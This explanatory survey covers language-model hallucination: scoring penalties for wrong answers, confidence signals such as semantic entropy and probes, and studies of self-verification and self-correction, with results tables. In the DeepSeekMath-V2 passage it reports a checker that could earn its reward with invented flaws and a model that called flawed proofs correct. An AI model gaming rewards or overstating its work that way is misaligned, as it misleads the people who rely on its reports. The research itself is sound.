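Fable 5.2 has by far the highest accuracy and the best net score, even though it guesses wrongly on over half of the questions it can't answer correctly. With a penalty of 3, it is level with the two Gemini models. With a penalty of 9, Argon does best despite having the lowest accuracy. These scores could be off by several points because they were calculated from rounded figures, and a model might answer fewer questions if told that each error loses nine points. But the ranking clearly depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized, so no single number can identify the most reliable model.

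Small models can be cautious too. Claude 4.5 Haiku was only 16% accurate in the original test, but its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at high effort. According to OpenAI, caution need not require a powerful model, because a model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to determine whether it has learned enough to answer. But a low hallucination rate means little by itself. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its net score of zero would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original study.

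The questions are deliberately hard and the models can't look anything up, so these rates don't estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. They show that some developers now build models that decline to answer instead of guessing. AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index, so a widely quoted ranking now penalises false answers, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. It is unknown whether this has changed how companies train their models.

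### Confidence in everyday answers

Questions about public information tend to need qualified answers more than outright refusals. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its chatbot benchmark. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored whether the answers were accurate, current, consistent and balanced, and whether they expressed uncertainty and cited good sources.

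Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. The most common problem was that chatbots did not express doubt when they should have. They sometimes presented old information as current, including policies and figures that had since changed. Several also presented one nation's rule as if it applied across the UK, when the rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

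An answer of this kind can be true for most people who ask but false for the rest because it omits the words "in England". A reader in Scotland has no hint that it might not apply. A grader with a single reference answer could easily mark it correct.

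## Whether a model can measure its own uncertainty

To express doubt in the right places, a chatbot needs some signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. Without outside information, that signal has to come from the model itself. It could be token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, the model's internal state, or the confidence it states when asked.

Researchers usually compare confidence signals by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC does not measure calibration, so a signal that assigns 90% confidence to every correct answer and 89% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1.

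### Token probabilities

Token probabilities cost nothing extra, because the model computes them anyway, but there is more than one way to turn them into a single number. An answer's probability shrinks with every token, so developers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Suppose a question has two options of four tokens each, and the logarithms add up to −2 for the first option and −6 for the second. Using the totals, the first option's share of the probability is

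e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁶) = 98%

Using the averages, −0.5 and −1.5, it is only 73%. Token probabilities also mix doubt about the answer with doubt about its wording.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the wording problem with a second question. They showed a model the original question and its own answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The signal is the probability the model gives to "True":

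P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If the next token is "True" with probability 0.44 and "False" with probability 0.06, P(True) is 88%.

For the largest model they tested, which had 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct far more often than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed close to 50%. Twenty examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for programs and mathematical solutions than for short answers.

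Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately. A model has difficulty rejecting its own wrong answers because it already rates them as plausible.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether the second question is worth asking. Five open models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers difficult school science, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. The table shows AUROC for the two ways of using token probabilities and for P(True).

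| Model | Science: average | Science: total | Science: P(True) | Misconceptions: average | Misconceptions: total | Misconceptions: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
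| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On the science questions, P(True) was the best signal for three of the models, though the averages it beat did little better than guessing. On the misconceptions, the totals beat P(True) for every model and don't require asking the model a second question. The last two models got only about 28% of the science questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so their science results are weak evidence about self-verification.

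If Qwen-7B answers only the half of the science questions on which it is most confident, its error rate is 36% when confidence is measured with the averages, 15% with the totals and 12% with P(True). On the misconceptions, the corresponding rates are 39%, 26% and 35%. The totals also select different answers, so some of their advantage may come from better answers rather than a better signal.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect a mistake in fragile reasoning but miss a fluent false statement. This is plausible because a learned misconception can lead the model both to give a wrong answer and to judge it true. But the two sets of questions behind this comparison differ in many other ways, and the tests covered only small models and multiple-choice questions.

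### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers when asked again. The two-answer method that Kalai and colleagues tested uses this fact, and the detector for faulty images measures a similar instability within a single generation. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned it into a general measure. They sampled ten answers to each question and had a language model group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy is then

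SE = − Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

The sum runs over the different meanings, and P(c) is the probability of meaning c. When token probabilities aren't available, P(c) can be estimated by the share of answers with meaning c.

Suppose ten answers about when a railway station opened fall into three meanings. Six mean 1872, three mean 1915 and one means 1890:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

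The measure would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each had a different meaning. If it compared exact wording instead, ten differently worded answers that all meant 1872 would also score 2.30. The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so it would be 0.90 whichever year was right.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording, and 0.687 for a classifier that used the model's internal state. The classifier did worse still when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training on labelled answers, so it doesn't have this weakness.

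Uncertainty is harder to measure in longer texts, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims whose questions got inconsistent answers were more likely to be false.

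The grouping can make a correct answer look doubtful, as it did in one case by separating "1998" from "1 October 1998". A request for a good novel would also produce high entropy, because many answers are acceptable. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation, although *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that takes less and estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal state.

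The more serious limit is that the method detects only errors that vary. Farquhar and colleagues call these "confabulations", meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and exclude errors that a model makes consistently. Confusingly, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for errors that persist however one runs the model.

### Classifiers trained on the internal state

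A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal state at one layer and one token to estimate whether the model's answer is correct. Training it requires many answers already marked right or wrong.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the choice of token matters a great deal. If a model writes that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city, the best place to look is the word "Hartford" and not the end of the sentence. These are AUROC values for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

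| Signal | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the output | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The probe at the end of the question scored 0.76 on trivia before the model had written anything. So probes must partly detect how likely the model is to get the question right, rather than whether a particular answer is true.

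Probes transfer poorly to different kinds of task. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat the token scores within the answer, which need no training. Transfer worked best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi found a similar pattern with classifiers based on individual neurons.

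Other papers report more encouraging results. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on many datasets at once and reports evidence that models have a shared representation of truth. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements carried over to short-answer questions, but only in more capable models. The 2025 paper did not test models as advanced as GPT-4, and it leaves open whether the signal affects what a model writes.

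Results for code are also mixed. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, predicted program correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.90. The method could transfer to other programming tasks, but its performance often fell. Finding faulty lines was harder, though in the best setting, the top three suggestions for a program already known to be wrong included a faulty line 81% of the time.

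A probe may also classify an error as correct when the model recalls it strongly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguished errors caused by strong but misleading associations from errors with no basis in what the model had learned. The internal states behind the first kind largely overlapped with those behind correct answers, so standard detectors failed to catch these errors. For example, if a model wrongly names Einstein because he is strongly associated with the Nobel Prize, its internal states could look much like those behind a correct answer about him.

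### When the internal state favours a better answer

Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to choose between answers, sampling 30 for each question and selecting the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. This made little difference on trivia questions that Mistral usually got right. Accuracy rose more, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points, on questions where Mistral usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or gave the two about equally often.

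The model's internal state therefore sometimes contains information that favours the right answer, even though the model usually states a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the pressure to produce likely text may override signals about which answer is true.

A user could expect smaller gains than the largest ones reported, because those come from groups of questions that the researchers could identify only with an answer key. The probe also needed marked answers for training, and it can't supply an answer that is missing from all 30 samples. The researchers present the method as a way to study models rather than to fix their errors.

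### Testing for introspection

A probe lets an outside observer read a signal that the model itself may not use. The Polish models that Brzezinka studied, for example, had a clear signal of familiarity but almost never declined to answer. Introspection would require a model to report something about its own state.

Kadavath and colleagues came closer to testing this by training models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. If 20 of a model's 30 sampled answers to a question were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of that question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems. Training on more kinds of task raised the last figure to 0.752, even though the added tasks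 included no school mathematics problems.

These predictions might reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own performance somewhat better than the other's. This suggests that the predictions contain some information specific to the model, but the effect was small, and the models had learned to make these predictions from marked examples. The result does not show that a model can inspect its own computation and report what it finds.

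### Confidence stated in words

The easiest signal for a user to get is the model's own stated confidence. Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages were worse calibrated than token probabilities. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so a wrong answer usually came with higher stated confidence than a right one. The models reported the most confidence about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name.

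An observer could reverse a reliably backwards signal and get an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72, but only if the signal were also backwards on other questions, which seems doubtful. The test included many questions about invented things, and the paper describes it only briefly. The models in the paper's main experiment had 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to leading systems.

### What an observer can learn from text alone

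Mason and Anand argue that the problem is what users are allowed to see. They prove two theorems about observers who see only the text of an answer.

The first concerns a question such as what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. Suppose the study exists in one possible world but not in another. An honest model must give the correct conclusion in the first world and decline to answer in the second, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε. But the model receives the same question in both worlds, so the probability of each response is the same in both. The two probabilities would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below one half, so no model can meet both requirements.

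The arithmetic is right, but the theorem assumes that the model stays the same while the world changes. A world in which the study exists may also have training data that mentions it, which would produce a different model. The theorem applies only when nothing about the study reached the model, in which case no person or machine could do better. Giving the observer token probabilities wouldn't help, because an unchanged model assigns the same probabilities in both worlds. Mason and Anand accept that the model needs information about the world to avoid this result.

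The second theorem assumes that the model has access to documents and that its supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking. If checking a claim would exceed that limit, the supervisor gets the same evidence whether the claim is true or invented, and so gives the same reward. Training then changes the model's parameters in the same way in both cases. Mason and Anand conclude that the model can't learn to make the claim only when it is true.

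A proof checker confirmed that the changes to the parameters are identical, but the final step is informal and doesn't follow, because the same parameters can produce different answers when the documents differ. A model could also learn, from questions that are easier to check, to decline when its sources don't contain the answer, and then do the same for claims that nobody checked. The theorem does identify a real problem, since a reward can't directly distinguish two claims that look the same to the supervisor.

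Mason and Anand also prove that adding judges doesn't help if each one sees only the previous judge's output. The proof doesn't cover judges who look at the original answer again or consult a source. Their definition of a text-only observer also rules out asking the same question several times, which is how Farquhar and colleagues measured GPT-4's uncertainty without its token probabilities.

Their own experiment shows that text carries some information about which responses are invented. Four models answered 200 questions, half of which had no valid answer. Without checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. The researchers then checked the 30% that looked most suspicious and replaced the inventions with refusals. This raised the acceptable share to 87.6% when they chose responses by length, and to 90.2%, only 2.6 percentage points higher, when they used the entropy of the model's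 next-token probabilities.

Entropy separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.757. The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.88 in five other models, one of which has 671 billion parameters. The signal reversed for references, because the models produced invented citations more fluently than real ones. The paper is also inconsistent about whether invented content generally has low or high entropy.

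### Errors that are stable and certain

All of these signals have trouble detecting a wrong answer that a model gives every time with high probability. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers mean the same as the model's most probable answer. The table shows AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
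|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probe | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| Probe with help from a second model | 0.941 | 0.866 |

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Fifteen answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, while some correct answers vary a little and so look less certain. The probe is also worse at distinguishing these errors from correct answers, though its performance drops less.

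Among Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with up to 70 billion, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If the pattern continues, checking whether a model's answers agree will become less useful for detecting errors as models improve, because a growing share of the remaining errors will be consistent.

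Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested whether a model can be certain and wrong even when it has learned the right answer. They first selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. Then they put each question in a new setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. They measured the model's certainty in these cases by token probability, by the gap in probability between its two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy.

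Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Post-training seemed to make the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5. After post-training, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

Any imperfect signal will show some overlap between right and wrong answers, so the stability of these errors is more informative. The researchers compared the child's request with a second setting, in which a student named Bob answers test questions. For Mistral on trivia, 28% of the high-certainty errors found in either setting occurred in both, compared with about 5% for random groups of errors of the same size. The second setting is a questionable test of knowledge, though, because it describes Bob as the weaker student, who only needs to pass. A wrong answer may simply fit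 that story, which isn't a problem with the child's request.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), checked whether the models really had the knowledge missing from their answers by pushing their internal states in a direction meant to make answers more accurate. This corrected up to 22% of the errors on facts that the models had seemed to know, but less than 8% of the errors on other facts. A push can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so the difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained. Probes trained specifically on high-certainty errors beat general methods by only 1% to 5%.

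Limited memory may also produce such errors. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats factual recall as deciding whether a statement belongs to a finite list of facts. It argues that because false statements far outnumber facts, a model with limited memory accepts some false statements with high confidence, even when it can abstain.

Tan and colleagues got their best results by giving each answer to a second model and training another probe on that model's internal state. This works because models tend to differ in their self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated one. The improvement comes from information the first model lacks, and the method will still miss any error that both models have learned.

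## Whether a model can find and correct its own mistakes

A confidence score can indicate that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't locate the mistake or supply a better answer. Many systems therefore have the model check its own output for errors (self-verification) and then revise it (self-correction). Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) question this approach in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asking why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one in the first place.

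### When checking is easier than solving

One reply is that checking can take much less work than solving. In a four-by-four Sudoku, each row, column and two-by-two box must contain the numbers 1 to 4. To check a filled-in grid, you look at 12 groups of four numbers. If ten cells are empty, there are over a million ways to fill them. The rules eliminate most of these quickly in a puzzle this small, but as the grid gets larger, the work of solving it grows much faster than the work of checking it.

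A filled-in grid contains everything needed to check it, but to check the sentence "She was born on 12 March" from memory, a model needs the same fact it would need to say when she was born. Kalai and colleagues' proof about rare facts depends on this.

Many errors fall between these two cases, because the model has learned the necessary facts but failed to use them. For example, GPT-4 produced false factorisations but identified most of them as false in a separate conversation. Having the model check its answer can in principle correct such errors.

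Recognising a fact can also be easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it. When further training moved on to other subjects, they remained better at recognising the right answer than at producing it.

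Real basketball scores from around 2013 gave a similar result. GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. Given one correct score and one altered score, the model would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88).

This helps someone choose between two candidate answers, but not someone who has none. If the model checked birthdays equally well and went through all 365 dates, it would accept the right date 80% of the time and would also accept about 44 wrong ones.

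A model that checks an outdated claim may confirm it, even if it would give the current answer when asked. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact in later training, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Similarly, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were more likely to accept the wrong song for a music chart position if that song had held the same position a week earlier or later.

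### The first tests of self-correction

Early reports of self-correction were optimistic. Huang and colleagues repeated some of those experiments on school mathematics, multiple-choice common-sense questions, and questions that require several facts. A model answered each question, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds.

In the earlier studies, researchers used the correct answers to tell when a model was right, and then stopped asking it to revise. The table shows accuracy with and without this help.

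| Model and questions | First answer | Revised until correct | Two revisions, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, several facts | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, several facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

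With the answer key, the model keeps every right answer and retries only the wrong ones, so even random guessing looks like self-correction. The common-sense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had picked a new option at random in each of two more attempts, it would have fixed half of its errors and reached 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

Without the answer key, a revision can also spoil a right answer:

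change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and d is the share of right answers that it spoils. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on mathematics, or about 21 right answers for every wrong one. Spoiling 5% of its right answers would have lowered its accuracy even if it had repaired every error. A more accurate model therefore needs better checking for revision to improve its results.

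Huang and colleagues found two other problems with the earlier evidence. A method in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers scored 83.0% on school mathematics with nine responses per question, but a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. In a writing task, revision had seemed to help because the request to revise contained instructions that the original prompt lacked. When the researchers added these instructions to the original prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

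### A checker that rejects right answers

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on problems for which a simple program can check any answer without a solution to compare it with. In Game of 24, the model had to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguised the same task with unrelated words.

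GPT-4 proposed an answer and checked it in a separate query, then tried again until it accepted one or ran out of attempts. In another version, a program checked the answers. The last two columns come from separate tests of GPT-4's judgement.

| Problem | Single answer | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
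| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

A program can check a colouring by looking once at each connection, but a check that is easy for a program can still be hard for a language model. GPT-4 rejected almost every valid colouring, and its criticisms often mentioned connections that didn't exist. Its overall accuracy was still 72.4%, but only because most of the proposed colourings were wrong. Self-verification helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected relatively few correct plans.

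When the program did the checking, detailed feedback helped a good deal in Blocksworld but made little difference elsewhere. When GPT-4 was asked the same question up to 15 times without feedback, it solved 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% of the problems, in the order of the table. Most of the gain therefore came from having many attempts and a reliable way to recognise a good one. Like Huang and colleagues' answer key, the program is an external check, but it can also be used on problems that nobody has solved.

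### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well models can select their own good answers. They call the benefit the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Each model generated 128 answers to every question and scored each answer once. The researchers then kept the answers that scored above a threshold and measured the gap in accuracy between the kept answers and the full set. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and 30 of these score above the threshold along with 20 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. A gap of zero means the model selects no better than chance.

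These are results for three sizes of Qwen-2, tested before post-training on factual questions and on four-by-four Sudokus:

| Parameters | Facts: accuracy | Facts: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The largest model almost tripled its accuracy on Sudoku by discarding its own bad solutions, but none of the models gained much on factual questions. This would be expected, since a Sudoku solution is easier to check than a birthday. The smaller models gained nothing on Sudoku either, so a model needs some skill at reasoning before it can benefit from an easy check.

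The near-zero gap on facts seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models recognise facts before they can recall them. The results probably differ because the two studies used different wrong answers. Song and colleagues' models judged their own mistakes, which they already found plausible, while Davidson and colleagues' models judged wrong answers that someone else had supplied.

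A model can also train on the answers it keeps, then repeat the process. In Song and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, perhaps because they failed to recognise rare correct solutions and so stopped producing them.

The gap widened with a stronger checker but narrowed with a stronger generator, because the stronger generator's remaining errors were harder to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction.

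### Overlooking one's own errors

A model may have the knowledge to correct an error and still not do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same mistake into either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 equals 3 when it came from the user, but ended its reply without correcting it when the claim appeared to be its own.

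Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (success after the model's "own" error / success after the user's error)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop from the first rate to the second. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

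This figure doesn't show how often models overlook errors in normal use, because Tsui wrote or selected the errors and presented them as the model's own. In another test, he took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The design also can't separate the effect of who made an error from the effect of where it appears, since a user's message calls for a reply, while a finished answer gives the model little reason to continue.

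The main cause seems to be training. In the ordinary post-training datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, which is consistent with their ability to recover from the wrong steps that von Recum and colleagues inserted.

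Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, which is good evidence that the models could already make many of the corrections. The prompt is less certain to help in practice, because the main tests contained only wrong answers. In normal use, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, and the same prompt might lead a model to abandon a right one, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Finding an error may also be harder than fixing it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could repair a mistake if told where it was, but could not find it themselves.

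Models also tend to rate their own work highly. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. The models did not score anyone else's answers in that test, so they may simply be lenient in general. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes mathematical proofs, reports that writing and checking a proof in the same conversation led to circular reasoning. The system therefore gives the two jobs to separate agents.

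For other kinds of output, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) similarly recommends that the model review its work in a new session. This removes the earlier reasoning and any sign that the text is the model's own, but it doesn't remove a misconception the model has learned, because the model's parameters are the same in both sessions.

### Training a model to check its work

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether learning to solve problems also teaches a model to check solutions, and the reverse. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. The second copy was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that it couldn't succeed by always accepting. In both cases, a program determined the reward by comparing final answers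 with an answer key.

The first two columns of results show average accuracy on six sets of problems. The last three show how accurately the models judged solutions from a different model.

| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
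| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained to check became about as good at solving problems as the copies trained to solve them. Their reasoning was also shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens as the copy trained to solve. Chen and colleagues believe it learned to stop and check only when something was probably wrong.

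The paper also concludes that learning to solve does not improve checking. The table supports this for the two smaller models, but in the largest one, training to solve improved checking by 4.4 points, compared with 5.0 from training to check. The asymmetry may therefore shrink as models grow. It is also unclear whether the results extend beyond mathematics.

Checking a final answer against a key doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it is valid, and many proofs have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore had mathematicians mark proofs written by a model. A complete proof scored 1, a mostly sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. They then trained a checker to predict these marks and list any problems in the proof.

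The checker could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark, even if it made up the flaw it reported. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second checker, also on experts' marks, to judge whether the reported problems were real. The average quality of the first checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the second checker also measured this improvement.

Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Before this training, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws in them. The new reward was

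reward = 0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × mark for the self-assessment

The model scores 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate assessment, 0.24 for a flawed proof whose flaws it describes accurately, and 0 for a flawed proof that it presents as perfect. Unlike the benchmarks that reward guessing, this scheme rewards the model for admitting a failure.

For the hardest problems, the finished model started by writing 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model usually found real flaws in its own work.

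These results show that language models can learn to correct their own mistakes, at least in mathematics, despite early failures. DeepSeekMath-V2 gets no outside information while it works on a problem, but it learned to check its work from an outside signal in training. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced human marking with automatic labels, but those labels came from checkers that had learned from experts. Chen and colleagues' models likewise learned from an answer key that they don't have when they answer.

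An outside signal is more reliable for checking a model's answer than for training the model to spot errors. An answer key shows whether a particular answer is correct. Marks used in training can only teach the model what errors tend to look like, so it may still miss an unfamiliar kind of error.

### Checking research proofs in ordinary language

Several mathematical systems from 2026 write proofs in ordinary English and have language models check them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Rethlas, in which one agent writes a proof and another reviews it, and OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another decides whether they are real. On one algebra problem, GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof by itself, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. Google DeepMind's Aletheia similarly writes, checks and revises in a loop.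 According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aletheia solved six of the ten research problems in the FirstProof test.

Self-verification is only part of why these systems succeed. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that Rethlas can look up theorems and Aletheia can search the literature, so both also use outside information. In another system, Danus, many agents share a store of claims that a language model has reviewed. If the reviewer accepts a false claim, other agents may build on it, much as an early mistake spreads through a single long answer.

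*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) measured how well leading models judge proofs written by other models. For the last column, the model must also give a sound reason for rejecting the proof.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 50.3% |
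| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-4 rejected nearly every valid colouring in 2024, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are more likely to accept an invalid proof than to reject a valid one. If 30 of 100 proofs were valid, GPT-5.5 would accept about 24 valid proofs and 19 invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 would accept 29 valid proofs and 43 invalid ones, so most of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. The test dates from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

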